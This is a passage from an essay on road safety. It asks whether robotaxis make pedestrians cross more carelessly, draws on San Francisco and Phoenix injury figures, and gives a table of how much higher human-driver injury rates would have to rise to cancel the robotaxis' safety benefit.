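Citywide crash figures are too crude to measure this risk. Streetsblog NYC reports that San Francisco had 2,896 traffic injuries in 2023 and 2,907 in 2025, an increase of 0.4%. (The article's figure of 2.6% does not match its own counts.) These counts include drivers and passengers, and a fall in their injuries could easily hide a small rise among pedestrians. In Phoenix, pedestrian deaths rose from 80 in 2019 to 109 in 2023, but they also rose across the country, and robotaxis were a small part of the city's traffic. A proper test would need the before-and-after street counts described earlier, which do not appear to have been published.

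It is possible to work out how large the effect would have to be to cancel the robotaxis' own safety advantage. Waymo's figures imply that its cars injure 93% fewer pedestrians per mile than human drivers do. Suppose robotaxis replace some human driving and the total distance driven stays the same. Pedestrian injuries across the city would be back where they started if bolder crossing raised the rate for human drivers by the following amount:

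| Robotaxis' share of miles driven | Increase that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 93% |

While robotaxis are rare, even a slight change in how people cross in front of other cars could do more harm than the robotaxis prevent. Fewer people will have changed how they cross than when robotaxis are common, but most of the cars they step in front of will have human drivers. New York's law requires the city to keep educating the public about road users' rights and duties, and that campaign could warn pedestrians that most cars still have a driver who may not stop.
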